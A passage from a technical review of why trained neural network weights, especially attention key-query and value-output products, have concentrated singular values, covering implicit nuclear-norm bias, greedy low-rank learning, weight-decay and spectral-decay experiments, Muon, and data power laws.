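Training can miss the smallest nuclear norm even when x stays finite. If the known 0 is replaced by 0.01, the problem becomes Cosse and Demanet's example with its columns swapped. The matrix then has rank one at x = 100 and its smallest nuclear norm at x = 0.01, but training that starts from a positive determinant ends with x at 100 or above. Neither version strictly contradicts the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues. In the first, the solutions have no finite limit. In the second, the conjecture concerns symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, which must have x of at least 100.

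### Learning one direction at a time

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, analysed how training proceeds and used this to find a strict counterexample. They again took X = UUᵀ with a tiny initial U. While U is close to zero, gradient flow multiplies it by e^(tQ), where Q is minus the gradient of the loss at X = 0. The direction with the largest eigenvalue of Q outgrows the rest exponentially, so X is nearly rank one by the time it has a noticeable size. X then settles near a rank-one solution. If another direction would still reduce the loss, the strongest such direction grows next, and X moves towards a rank-two solution. This continues until X reaches a solution that no further direction can improve.

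If the data include every entry of a target matrix, the formulas are simple. An eigenvalue with target μ stays near zero until about time

ln(1/α) / (2μ)

and then jumps to μ. With α at one millionth, targets of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 appear at about times 6.9, 13.8 and 69.

Li, Luo and Lyu call the corresponding algorithm greedy low-rank learning. They prove that gradient flow follows it through the first stage if the strongest direction is unique, and through later stages under further technical assumptions. With three or more factors, the initial weights need not be as small, so they expect the effect to appear more often in practice.

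Their counterexample is a 4 by 4 symmetric matrix in which the only known entries are 1 at position (1, 3), 100 at positions (1, 4) and (2, 3), and their mirror images. In a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, two diagonal entries add up to at least twice the off-diagonal entry that links them, so the diagonal here sums to at least 400. The nuclear norm of such a matrix equals its diagonal sum, and a completion of rank two attains 400. Every completion of rank one has a nuclear norm of at least 20,002. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small starting point converges to a completion of rank one, with about 50 times the smallest possible nuclear norm.

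A nuclear-norm bias and greedy growth of rank predict the same result when there are enough data that the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank. Their predictions differ when data are scarce. They also differ for strong directions, because a nuclear-norm penalty shrinks large singular values as much as small ones, whereas greedy growth lets a strong direction become as large as the data require. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) also treats minimising rank as the more useful description. It extends the experiments to tensors, arrays with more than two dimensions, whose factorisation corresponds to a kind of nonlinear network.

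Greedy growth does not guarantee low rank at the end of training. In the fully observed case, training reaches the target matrix whatever its rank, though it learns the strong directions first. On this account, a language model would end up with low-rank products only if a few directions were enough to fit the text, or if training stopped before the weaker ones had grown.

### Attention as a support-vector problem

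Sheen and colleagues write that Gunasekar and colleagues showed implicit nuclear-norm minimisation and that Arora and colleagues extended the result to deeper products. This is true only in the commuting case, and Arora and colleagues presented their paper as a challenge to the general claim. But the attention result does not depend on the 2017 conjecture, because attention involves a different kind of problem.

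Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, analysed a single head with the output

vᵀ Xᵀ softmax(X K Qᵀ z)

The rows of X are the tokens of a sequence, z is a vector that supplies the query, and v is a fixed vector that turns the attention output into one number. Each sequence has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and its best token is the token x with the highest score y(v·x). Since the output is a weighted average over tokens, the loss is lowest when the best token gets all the attention weight. Softmax gives a token all the weight only in the limit of infinitely large attention scores, so the loss keeps falling as W = KQᵀ grows, and the question is which direction W grows in.

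A support-vector machine is a classifier with the smallest weights that separate two classes by a fixed margin. Here the problem is to separate tokens: find the smallest W for which

(x_best − x)ᵀ W z ≥ 1

for every wrong token x in every training sequence. "Smallest" can refer to the Frobenius norm or to the nuclear norm. Suppose that two sequences require only that W₁₁ and W₂₂ be at least 1. The smallest Frobenius norm gives the identity matrix, which has rank two. The smallest nuclear norm is 2, which the identity attains, but so does the matrix of four ones, which has rank one. In this case the nuclear norm permits a low-rank answer without requiring it.

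Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that the nuclear norm determines the solution when K and Q are separate, and that the Frobenius norm does when training adjusts one merged matrix W. But their theorem concerns the regularisation path. For each limit R, they take the K and Q that minimise the loss subject to ‖K‖² + ‖Q‖² ≤ 2R, and then let R grow. By the identity of Srebro and colleagues, this is the same as limiting the nuclear norm of KQᵀ to R, so the nuclear norm comes from an explicit limit on the weights.

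Their proofs about gradient descent cover only the merged matrix. Even for that matrix, training can settle on a token that is better only than its close competitors, unless the starting point or the data are favourable. For separate K and Q, they ran experiments on small random problems, in which the direction of KQᵀ moved steadily towards that of the nuclear-norm solution.

### The theorem of Sheen and colleagues

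Sheen and colleagues supplied a proof for gradient flow on separate K and Q, using the same one-head model. Its premises are:

- The model has one layer and one head, no feed-forward part, and an output vector v that training never changes.
- The task is to assign one of two labels, with the loss exp(−y × output), and gradient flow uses the whole dataset.
- Some matrix W separates the best token from all the others in every sequence, and each best token is unique.
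- Within a sequence, all the wrong tokens have the same score, though the researchers say that small differences would be acceptable.
- The loss at the start is no higher than that of a model that picks a wrong token in one sequence and the best token in all the others.
- The head is at least as wide as the token vectors.
- K and Q are diagonal. Each diagonal entry of KQᵀ starts at zero, but the matching entries of K and Q are not both zero.
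- As the weights grow without bound, W divided by its smallest margin approaches a limit.

Under these premises, the limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all diagonal matrices that satisfy the support-vector constraints. The premise about the starting loss can be hard to meet. If the gap between best and wrong scores is the same in every sequence and attention starts out uniform, the gap must be about L ln n for n sequences of L tokens, or about 35 for a thousand sequences of five tokens.

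Diagonal weights reduce the nuclear norm to the l1 norm, so the theorem does favour few non-zero entries.

A second theorem drops the diagonal restriction but requires K and Q to start with singular vectors that match the data. The best tokens of different sequences must be perpendicular to one another, and so must the queries. Each query must be parallel to its own best token, and the wrong tokens must come in pairs whose components perpendicular to the best token cancel. Gradient flow then keeps the singular vectors fixed and changes only the singular values. Similarly, commuting measurements keep the eigenvectors fixed in the proof of Gunasekar and colleagues.

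Under these data conditions, minimising the nuclear norm can explain little about low rank. Each training sequence constrains a different singular value, which cannot be zero. The limit therefore has rank n, the number of sequences, and has full rank if there are as many sequences as dimensions. The same matrix also minimises the Frobenius norm, because the constraints no longer interact. So the version of the theorem that is closer to real weights does not show a preference for low rank.

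### The premises and real pretraining

Some of the gaps between the theorem and pretraining are matters of scale, but others remove the mechanism.

Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that a solution of either support-vector problem has rank at most n, the number of training examples. They also proved that almost every dataset is separable if the token vectors have at least n entries and at least T − 1, where T is the number of tokens per sequence. In pretraining, every position in a text supplies its own query, so n is in the trillions, while the token vectors have only a few thousand entries. The rank bound is therefore far above the largest rank the weight matrix could have, and the separability result does not apply.

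The weights in the theorem grow without limit because the loss is lowest when one token gets all the attention. In ordinary text, several words can follow the same context, and the loss may be lowest when a head mixes tokens. If the ideal attention weights on two tokens are 0.7 and 0.3, the ideal difference between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and a larger difference raises the loss. Tarzanagh and colleagues found that attention has to combine several tokens in this way when a nonlinear layer follows it.

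The theorem applies only in the limit where the weights grow without bound, but the matrix norms that Borodin and colleagues tracked in OLMo 2 peaked during training. In the diagonal model, each entry of W equals w₀² sinh(p), where w₀ sets its starting scale and p is the total pull that training has exerted on it. Take w₀ = 0.02, a common starting scale for transformer weights, and suppose the largest entry has reached 10. An entry with half as much pull is then about 220 times smaller than the largest, but one with 90 percent as much is still a third as large. If those percentages stayed the same as the weights grew without bound, both entries would shrink to zero relative to the largest.

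The matrix-factorisation results require the weights to start close to zero. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, counts this among the impractical assumptions on which much of the theory relies. If an attention head has the 4096 by 128 matrices of Llama-2-7B and its weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, its key-query product starts with 128 singular values of similar size, from about 1.1 to 2.3. The theorem of Sheen and colleagues does not require small initial weights, but it requires the key-query product to start at zero.

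Gunasekar and colleagues warned that the bias depends on the step size, and that momentum can push training off the path that leads to the minimum-norm solution. Adam can also change which solution training reaches. In the problem x + 2y = 2 with x = u² and y = v², gradient flow on u and v favours y because v grows at twice the proportional rate of u. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so u and v move by nearly equal steps while the gradients keep their signs and change slowly. If u and v start equal, they stay nearly equal, and training ends near x = y = 2/3. The sum x + y is then about 1.33, compared with 1.2 for direct gradient descent on x and y and a minimum of 1.

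Attention heads in real models have far fewer dimensions than the token vectors, so the support-vector problem has a limit on rank and is no longer convex. Tarzanagh and colleagues show that the limit makes no difference if the problem without it has a solution whose rank is within the limit, but there is no particular reason to expect such a solution with pretraining data.

The fixed vector v determines which token is best. In a transformer with many layers, the value and output matrices and every later layer change during training, so the best token can change too.

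### What survives

Factorisation changes which solutions gradient descent tends to find. Under gradient flow, the singular values of a product of two matrices grow in proportion to their size, so strong directions develop before weak ones. This applies to a head's key-query and value-output products, though Adam weakens the effect. Ordinary random initialisation also weakens it, because the weak directions are already fairly large when training starts. The effect is a reason to expect somewhat concentrated singular values in those products, but not the smallest nuclear norm.

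The evidence for the effect in nonlinear networks comes from experiments on how weights change during training. Balzano and colleagues show the difference between trained and initial weights in the second-to-last layer of four networks, including a Vision Transformer trained on small photographs. In each, training changed a small share of this difference's singular values and left the rest small. Adding a low-rank change to a random starting matrix gives a full-rank matrix whose singular values roughly match those Staats and colleagues found in pretrained language models, with a random-looking bulk and few outliers.

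## Changing the penalty: stronger weight decay and explicit nuclear-norm training

Training runs can test the nuclear-norm explanation. If weight decay lowers the rank of attention products, stronger decay should lower it further. If ordinary training already keeps the nuclear norm of each weight matrix small, an explicit nuclear-norm penalty should change little.

### More weight decay

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* tests different strengths of weight decay in language models pretrained from scratch with AdamW. The models used Llama-2 architectures trained on filtered educational web pages and an OLMo-2 architecture trained on its developers' own mix of text. They were then fine-tuned on six sets of worked reasoning problems. The table gives the decay that produced the lowest loss after pretraining and the decay that produced the best average results after fine-tuning.

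| Model | Pretraining tokens | Decay values tried | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B | 10 billion | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1B | 20 billion | ten, from 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 80 billion | 0, 0.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 30 billion | eleven, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5B | 210 billion | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

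They measured rank by the pseudo-rank, as Kobayashi and colleagues had. In the OLMo-2 model trained on 30 billion tokens, the pseudo-rank of both attention products fell steadily as weight decay rose. But at a decay of 0.1, the usual setting, both products were still close to full rank. For comparison, the product of two random 2048 by 128 matrices, the shape of this model's heads, has a pseudo-rank of about 93 percent.

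A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the combined key-query matrix but left the combined value-output matrix close to full rank. The contrast was sharper in the Llama-2 models, whose value-output rank barely changed up to a decay of 1.0. Above 1.0, that rank collapsed and performance dropped. The theory of Kobayashi and colleagues covers both matrix products but does not predict which will keep more rank.

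Kobayashi and colleagues saw a noticeable fall in pseudo-rank at a decay of 0.1. Their result may differ from that of the 30-billion-token OLMo-2 runs because their runs applied more decay in total. AdamW's decay, acting alone, multiplies each starting weight by about exp(−λS) over a run, where λ is the decay strength and S is the sum of the learning rates. S is about 56 in their language-model runs and about 3 in the OLMo-2 runs. The OLMo-2 model's random starting weights would keep about 73 percent of their size with λ = 0.1 and about 4 percent with λ = 1.0. Some of the effect of strong decay on rank may therefore come from erasing the random start. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the released OLMo-2-1B, which trained for far longer, is also nearly full-rank.

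In the 210-billion-token runs, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining validation loss from 2.6088 to 2.6208, and raising it to 1.0 increased the loss to 2.7064. Both stronger settings still gave noticeably better models after fine-tuning, and this advantage held across different fine-tuning learning rates, batch sizes and decay values.

The researchers conjecture that a lower-rank key-query matrix keeps a model from fitting noise in its pretraining text. But stronger decay also made it easier for a linear classifier to identify sentiment and topic from the activations, and it narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. Any of these three changes could explain the better fine-tuning, and the researchers describe all three as correlations.

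### Subtracting from every singular value

Ordinary weight decay scales all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, and *Spectral Weight Decay* replaces this scaling with a subtraction. The optimiser first computes new weights Z from the loss alone, with singular value decomposition Z = USVᵀ. The decay step then gives

W = Z − ηλ UVᵀ = U (S − ηλI) Vᵀ

where η is the learning rate, λ the decay strength and I the identity matrix. Every singular value falls by ηλ. Take again the matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, whose effective rank is 88. Subtracting 0.5 from every singular value lowers it to 73, and subtracting 0.9 lowers it to 22.

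Computing a full decomposition at every step would be too slow, but the update needs only the product UVᵀ, called the polar factor, which has the same singular vectors as Z but with every singular value replaced by 1. Repeated matrix multiplication can approximate it. The simplest such method starts from a scaled-down copy X of Z and repeatedly replaces X with ½X(3I − XᵀX). Each step keeps the singular vectors and changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The researchers use a similar five-step iteration.

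The subtraction only approximates the soft-thresholding that an exact nuclear-norm penalty requires. It pushes any singular value smaller than ηλ below zero, which reverses the direction of that component, whereas soft-thresholding would set the value to zero. In a model with 124 million parameters, exact soft-thresholding led to almost the same effective rank but a higher final loss, so the approximation does not explain the fall in rank.

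The researchers trained Llama-style models of 124, 257 and 500 million parameters on the same kind of educational web text. In the 257-million-parameter model, a penalty strength of 0.7 lowered the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no penalty, while validation loss rose by 1.10 percent. They then compressed models with SVD-LLM, which weights the truncation by the layer's inputs, and allowed the loss to rise by at most 4 percent. Within that limit, they could compress the 500-million-parameter model by a factor of 1.89 after spectral decay, compared with 1.14 after standard decay. It also ran 1.18 times as fast on a GPU, although the factorised models were faster than the originals only with large batches.

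Even plain truncation worked after such training. Cutting the 124-million-parameter model by a factor of 1.43 raised its loss from 3.113 to 3.149, a rise of about 4 percent in perplexity. The ordinarily trained LLaMA-7B lost all useful ability when plain truncation removed a fifth of its parameters. The two models differ greatly in size and training, but the difference between their results is far larger than the differences between compression methods on the spectral-decay model.

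An explicit nuclear-norm penalty also limits memorisation in a way that ordinary decay does not in the networks tested. A small network trained on 3,000 images of handwritten digits, with 60 percent of the labels replaced at random, reached 45.7 percent accuracy on clean test images without decay, 45.8 percent with ordinary decay and 63.6 percent with spectral decay. In a second experiment, BERT was fine-tuned on text with 60 percent of the labels replaced, and the penalty was applied to the fine-tuning update instead of the weights. Accuracy on news topics was 81.1 percent, against 78.4 percent with a squared penalty on the update.

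### A penalty that ignores size

A model can lower a nuclear-norm penalty by shrinking a matrix without changing its shape. González-Martínez and Liu (2026), in *SLORR*, therefore also used a ratio that scaling does not affect:

‖W‖*² / ‖W‖²

The denominator uses the Frobenius norm. The ratio is r for a matrix with r equal nonzero singular values, and so 1 for a rank-one matrix. Gradient descent on the ratio shrinks every singular value below ‖W‖²/‖W‖* and enlarges every one above it. In the example matrix this threshold is 199/109, about 1.8, so the ninety-nine small singular values would fall and the 10 would grow.

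They pretrained Llama-style models of 135 and 560 million parameters with and without this penalty, always using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. The penalised models had slightly higher perplexity before compression, but lower perplexity once truncation removed about 10 percent of the parameters in the transformer blocks. The gap widened as they removed more, with both plain truncation and SVD-LLM. The penalty added less than 1 percent to training time.

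Training the 135-million-parameter model for four or eight times as long made it harder to compress, with or without the penalty. This is evidence against the idea that weights become low-rank if training goes on long enough. It also supports the suggestion that Llama 3 compresses worse than the first LLaMA partly because it trained on far more text.

### What follows for the explanation

Suppose ordinary training behaved as if it minimised the loss plus μ times the nuclear norm of each weight matrix, for some unknown μ. Since the trained weights would minimise this sum, any other weights with a lower total nuclear norm would have a loss higher by at least μ times the difference. If a large reduction in nuclear norm raises the loss only slightly, μ must therefore be small. The 2.17-fold fall in effective rank does not give a value for μ, because effective rank ignores the scale of a matrix.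 But if pretraining already had a strong bias of this kind, removing most of the remaining weak directions would have raised the loss substantially, and it raised the loss only slightly.

This argument does not rule out a bias towards the smallest nuclear norm among solutions with exactly the same loss, because the penalised models had slightly higher loss. Such a bias would be too weak to explain low-rank weights, though, since ordinary training finds solutions with much higher rank than others with only slightly higher loss.

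The experiments provide less evidence about the theory of Kobayashi and colleagues, which concerns the product of two matrices. In a balanced head, the singular values of the query matrix are the square roots of those of the combined key-query matrix. If the product has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, its stable rank is 2.0. The query matrix then has one singular value of √10 and ninety-nine of 1, so its stable rank is 10.9. A head can therefore have a fairly concentrated product and much less concentrated factors, although any singular value that is exactly zero in the product is also zero in the factors.

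Penalising the nuclear norms of the query and key matrices separately is also not a stronger version of what ordinary decay does to them. For a balanced head whose product has singular values s1, s2 and so on, the sum of the two nuclear norms is

2 (√s1 + √s2 + ...)

whereas ordinary decay penalises s1 + s2 + .... The square roots press much harder on weak directions relative to strong ones. The large effect of an explicit penalty thus counts against a hidden nuclear-norm bias on each matrix, while the runs with stronger ordinary decay are the closer test for attention products.

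Training each weight matrix as a product of two matrices directly tests the link between ordinary weight decay and the nuclear norm. LoRITa does this, applying ordinary weight decay to both factors. González-Martínez and Liu used it for comparison when they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier that is not a transformer, from scratch. After truncation to 52 percent of its parameters, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 66.2 to 1.5 percent. With factored matrices and a weight decay of 0.3, accuracy fell only from 66.0 to 55.5 percent. Ordinary weight decay can therefore produce strongly compressible weights if every matrix is factored and the decay is strong enough.

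LoRITa did much less for a large Vision Transformer that had already finished training. After 30 more passes through the data and truncation to half the parameters, the ordinary model had 63.5 percent accuracy and the best LoRITa run had 67.2 percent. The size-independent penalty reached 80.1 percent in the same test, but lowered accuracy before truncation by 1.7 points.

### Adding the penalty late, or with another optimiser

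Reducing rank is also difficult once a language model has been pretrained. *Spectral Weight Decay* reports an experiment on a 124-million-parameter model already pretrained with standard decay. A thousand further steps with the spectral penalty cut its effective rank by 15.9 percent and raised its loss by 2.46 percent. During pretraining, the penalty had cut the larger model's rank by 54 percent while raising its loss by less than half as much. In a direct comparison on the 124-million-parameter model, the late penalty also raised loss substantially more than the early one at the same rank, and it had to be much stronger to change the rank appreciably. González-Martínez and Liu likewise found it hard to fine-tune language models with a low-rank penalty without harming their general abilities.

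The late runs used only 1.3 percent as many tokens as pretraining, so the model had little time to move what it had learned into fewer directions. Still, if the remaining directions were mostly unused noise, the model should not have needed much time to lose them. The different results from early and late penalties suggest that ordinary pretraining spreads useful information over many directions, although a model could have learned to manage with fewer.

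The optimiser affects how much the loss rises when rank is reduced. With ordinary weight decay of 0.1, Muon and SOAP, two optimisers that take account of the gradient's matrix structure, gave higher effective ranks than the others the researchers tried. Muon replaces each averaged gradient with its polar factor, so each update has the same size in all directions. Reaching an average effective rank of about 300 took a spectral decay strength of 0.8 with Adam, 0.4 with Muon and 4 with Lion, which uses only the signs of averaged gradients. As rank fell, the loss rose modestly with Adam and Lion but steeply with Muon. The researchers suggest that Muon's updates may counteract the penalty.

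Limiting the updates avoids some of this conflict. *NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) keeps Muon's limit on the spectral norm of each update and adds a limit on its nuclear norm. The best update under both limits keeps only the strongest directions of the averaged gradient and gives them equal size. Many low-rank updates can add up to a matrix of any rank, so the added limit doesn't force the weights to have low rank, but in practice it lowered their stable rank in every type of matrix.

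The table gives perplexities on WikiText-2 for Llama-style models of 1.8 billion parameters, before and after 40 percent compression with SVD-LLM.

| Optimiser | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 18.75 | 27.94 |
| Muon | 15.39 | 26.39 |
| NuMuon | 17.56 | 19.18 |

As with spectral decay, limiting the rank of updates makes a model more compressible but worse before compression. When Dolatabadi and colleagues limited every update in a smaller model to 5 percent of full rank, its perplexity was 29.13 before compression and 31.93 after 80 percent compression with Dobi-SVD. The Muon model, trained without the limit, went from 19.20 to 50.31.

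### When the loss ignores the size of the weights

Query-key normalisation makes the loss L ignore the size of the query and key matrices, which removes the usual reason to expect a nuclear-norm effect in attention. For the query matrix W, this means that L(αW) = L(W) for every positive α. Differentiating with respect to α at α = 1 gives

⟨∇L, W⟩ = 0

so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights, while decay moves the weights straight towards zero. Write W as its Frobenius norm ρ times a matrix Θ of norm one. Under gradient flow, *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* shows that decay acts directly only on ρ, which shrinks at the rate λρ. The squared penalty also no longer puts a price on the product, because the model can make both matrices as small as it likes without changing a single attention score.

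Weight decay can still act indirectly by keeping the weights small. An update of a given size then changes the direction of Θ more, so decay works partly like a higher learning rate. The proposition describes an idealised case, and its author notes that weight decay can still influence training with AdamW.

In the experiments, a small transformer is trained to compute (a + b) mod 97 from some of the 9,409 possible pairs. Networks on such tasks often memorise the training pairs long before they answer unseen ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. After memorisation, the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes, so almost all further change in the weights comes from the penalty. Ordinary decay then mostly rescales the matrices. Low-Rank Decay subtracts a multiple of the polar factor, as spectral weight decay does, and scales the amount to the size of the matrix.

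The model had two layers, 128-dimensional vectors and query-key normalisation. With 40 percent of the pairs used for training, Low-Rank Decay cut the stable rank of the query and key matrices from about 35 to about 3 within 500 steps. Under ordinary decay it stayed near 25, not far below the noise baseline of 32 for a 128 by 128 matrix. Test accuracy passed 95 percent within 3,000 steps under Low-Rank Decay and was still below 50 percent under ordinary decay. Across eleven training fractions and six decay strengths, the model generalised in a wider range of settings with Low-Rank Decay, mainly when trained on 40 to 60 percent of the pairs.

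The evidence is preliminary because it comes mostly from one task without repeated random seeds. The two penalties also covered different matrices, with ordinary decay applied to nearly all the weights, including the embeddings, and Low-Rank Decay applied only to the attention and feed-forward matrices. The author does not claim that the fall in rank caused the generalisation.

The scale argument also affects how to interpret the runs with stronger weight decay. OLMo-2 models normalise their queries and keys, so the identity between squared penalties and the nuclear norm does not apply to their key-query products. When a decay of 1.0 halved the rank of those products, it must have done so indirectly, for example by making the weights rotate faster or by erasing the random initialisation. The Llama-2 runs have no such normalisation and are better evidence for the theory, although their heads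 share key matrices and rotate queries and keys by position, which both weaken the identity.

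## Other causes of concentrated singular values: gradients, data and optimizers

Trained weight matrices have a few singular values far larger than chance would produce, though the matrices are not close to low-rank. Researchers have proposed several causes besides the nuclear norm: gradients that repeatedly point in the same directions, power laws in the training data, and the way the optimizer turns gradients into updates. These explanations could apply to every weight matrix, while the nuclear-norm theorems cover only the matrix products inside an attention head.

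### Gradients that stay in a few directions

A trained matrix is its random start plus the sum of all its updates. If every update has low rank and they all use the same few directions, the sum has low rank too, and the trained matrix has a random bulk of singular values with a few outliers. The updates must share directions because a thousand rank-one updates in different directions can add up to a matrix of rank 1000.

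The gradient for a layer's weights is EXᵀ, where the columns of X are the layer's inputs and the columns of E are the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs. Its rank is at most the smaller of the ranks of X and E, so the gradient is low-rank if either matrix is. *MSign* (2026) proves a version of this for all four attention matrices. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reports that the gradients of projection matrices had a very low stable rank throughout training. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows that the gradient for the inner layer of a two-layer network is usually close to a rank-two matrix, even when the data vary much more in some directions than in others.

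It is less certain whether the gradient's main directions stay the same during training. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon moves into the subspace spanned by the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. These eigenvectors are the directions along which the loss curves most, and the paper found that the subspace changes little over hundreds of steps or more. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) proves, for two-layer networks, a bound on how much each step changes the first layer's weights within a fixed subspace determined by the initial weights and gradient. But *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025) points out that earlier work on low-rank gradients also found the subspace unstable at times.

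Jaiswal, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for a link from low-rank gradients to low-rank weights in *From GaLore to WeLore*, later retitled *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*. They trained a 130-million-parameter model on web pages for 25,000 steps with Adam and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. At each checkpoint they computed the gradient on the same batch of text, compared it with the gradients at other checkpoints, and found its singular values.

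In the first block, the gradients of the query and key matrices kept changing throughout training, and a few singular values came to dominate them. The weights developed the same structure. In the seventh of the eleven blocks, the gradients of the feed-forward up- and down-projections soon stopped changing and did not become low-rank. The down-projection's weights did not become low-rank either. Jaiswal and colleagues conjecture that weights become low-rank by accumulating gradients within a low-rank subspace. This requires the gradient's strong directions to stay the same between checkpoints, but the measurements don't show whether they did.

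The released Llama-2-7B showed a similar pattern. Singular values were more concentrated in the query, key and gate-projection matrices than in the value and down-projection matrices, and more concentrated in the first and last blocks than in the middle. Discarding the singular values below 17.5 percent of each matrix's largest removed half of all the singular values in the model, but more than 90 percent of those in most query matrices. The same cut-off removes about 22 percent of the singular values in a random square matrix.

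Jaiswal and colleagues' proof that gradients align with the top Hessian eigenvectors does not work. On a quadratic loss with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, each step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the steep part of the gradient by 0.9 and the flat part by 0.99. After 100 steps, the steep part has shrunk to 0.003 percent of its original size and the flat part to 37 percent, so the gradient points almost entirely along the flat direction.

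Real gradients align with the steep directions, probably because noise and large steps keep the weights bouncing across them, but this bouncing adds little to the weights in the long run. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trained small image classifiers and then restricted each update to the top Hessian directions, and the training loss stopped falling. With only the remaining part of each update, training went on as before. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same when several machines train copies of a model and periodically average them. Gradients that lie in a few Hessian directions also need not be low-rank matrices. A Hessian eigenvector has one entry for every parameter in the model, and the part that belongs to one weight matrix can have any rank, like the random directions used to measure intrinsic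 dimension.

If gradients cause the concentration, it should appear without weight decay and in matrices that are not half of an attention product. The gate projection fits the second prediction. No nuclear-norm identity covers it, yet in Altaf's measurements of Qwen2.5-0.5B its stable rank was further below noise than that of any other matrix type. The value matrices, which are half of a product that such an identity covers, were the closest to noise.

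### Power laws in the data

A few words make up most of any text. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common word falls roughly as a power of k. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, derive singular values from this. They assume that the k-th most common token has a probability proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1, and that the tokens' embedding vectors v₁, v₂, ... have length one and are nearly perpendicular. The average of xxᵀ over the input text is then

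p₁ v₁v₁ᵀ + p₂ v₂v₂ᵀ + ...

If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, the eigenvalues of this matrix would be the token probabilities. The k-th singular value of the input matrix X is therefore proportional to k^(−α/2), until it reaches a floor set by the many rare tokens. With α = 1.2, the power law alone would give X a stable rank below 5.6, no matter how wide the model is.

The gradient for the layer's weights is a product with X as one factor, so Huang and colleagues bound its k-th singular value by a constant times k^(−α/2). The bound applies to the gradients of a layer that reads embeddings directly, and they do not derive the singular values of trained weights. Their assumption that token embeddings are perpendicular also cannot hold for every pair, since a space of 4096 dimensions cannot contain 32,000 mutually perpendicular embeddings.

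Deeper layers receive processed vectors instead of embeddings, but a power law can survive the processing. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) show this for Gaussian data passed through a random matrix and a polynomial nonlinearity. The eigenvalues of the output's covariance decay with the same exponent as the input's, apart from a logarithmic correction. Power laws in the input can't be the only source of power laws in representations, though. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites recordings from mouse visual cortex, where responses still followed a power law after the experimenters had removed the uneven variance from the images.

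Martin and Mahoney's heavy-tailed self-regularisation attributes power laws in the weights to training. Another explanation is that the weights inherit them from power laws in the data, which *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* calls "power-law in, power-law out". The paper derives a test for this explanation. If the data were the only cause, different architectures trained on the same data would have the same tail exponent, but the paper cites analyses in which the architecture changes the exponent.

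Properties of the data other than word frequency can also affect singular values. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic data before ordinary pretraining. They trained one version on step-by-step logical derivations generated from 247 rules, another on strings of nested brackets, and a third on simple algorithmic tasks such as sorting. With the derivations, the stable rank of the attention and feed-forward matrices kept falling throughout the symbolic training. With the brackets and the algorithmic tasks, it fell in the earliest steps and then levelled off.

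The researchers then replaced the embeddings and the output layer, kept the rest and trained every version on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Most of the models with symbolic training began this stage with a lower stable rank in their attention matrices than a randomly initialised model. In all of them, stable rank then dropped sharply and levelled off. At the end, the model that had started with derivations was the easiest to prune. Deleting 40 percent of its individual weights lowered its accuracy on a set of language tasks by 14.4 percent, compared with 24.7 percent for the model without symbolic training and 31.6 percent for the one that had started with algorithms. Deleting entries usually leaves a matrix with full rank, so these results are not evidence about low-rank truncation.

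Cheng, Aletras and Valentino ran each condition only once at full length, and sequence lengths differed between the kinds of symbolic data. The brackets and the sorting may also have been easier to learn, so training soon had little left to change. But the architecture and the number of symbolic tokens were about the same across conditions, so something about the data caused the difference.

### Muon's step

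Muon, an optimizer that developers have used for language models with up to a trillion parameters, changes the singular values of every update. For each weight matrix W:

1. It adds the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones, M = UΣVᵀ.
2. It replaces M with its polar factor UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to one.
3. It subtracts η UVᵀ from W, where η is the learning rate.

If M has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the strongest direction as along the weakest. Muon moves them equally far along all three. AdamW rescales each entry separately, so it does not equalise these distances.

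Muon can still produce outlying singular values in W, even though its steps are the same size in every direction. With step size η, a direction pushed the same way in each of T steps moves ηT, while one whose push changes sign at random moves about η√T. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that the stable rank of Muon-trained matrices was a small fraction of the maximum, though somewhat higher than under AdamW in the feed-forward matrices they tracked.

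### Muon and AdamW on the same data

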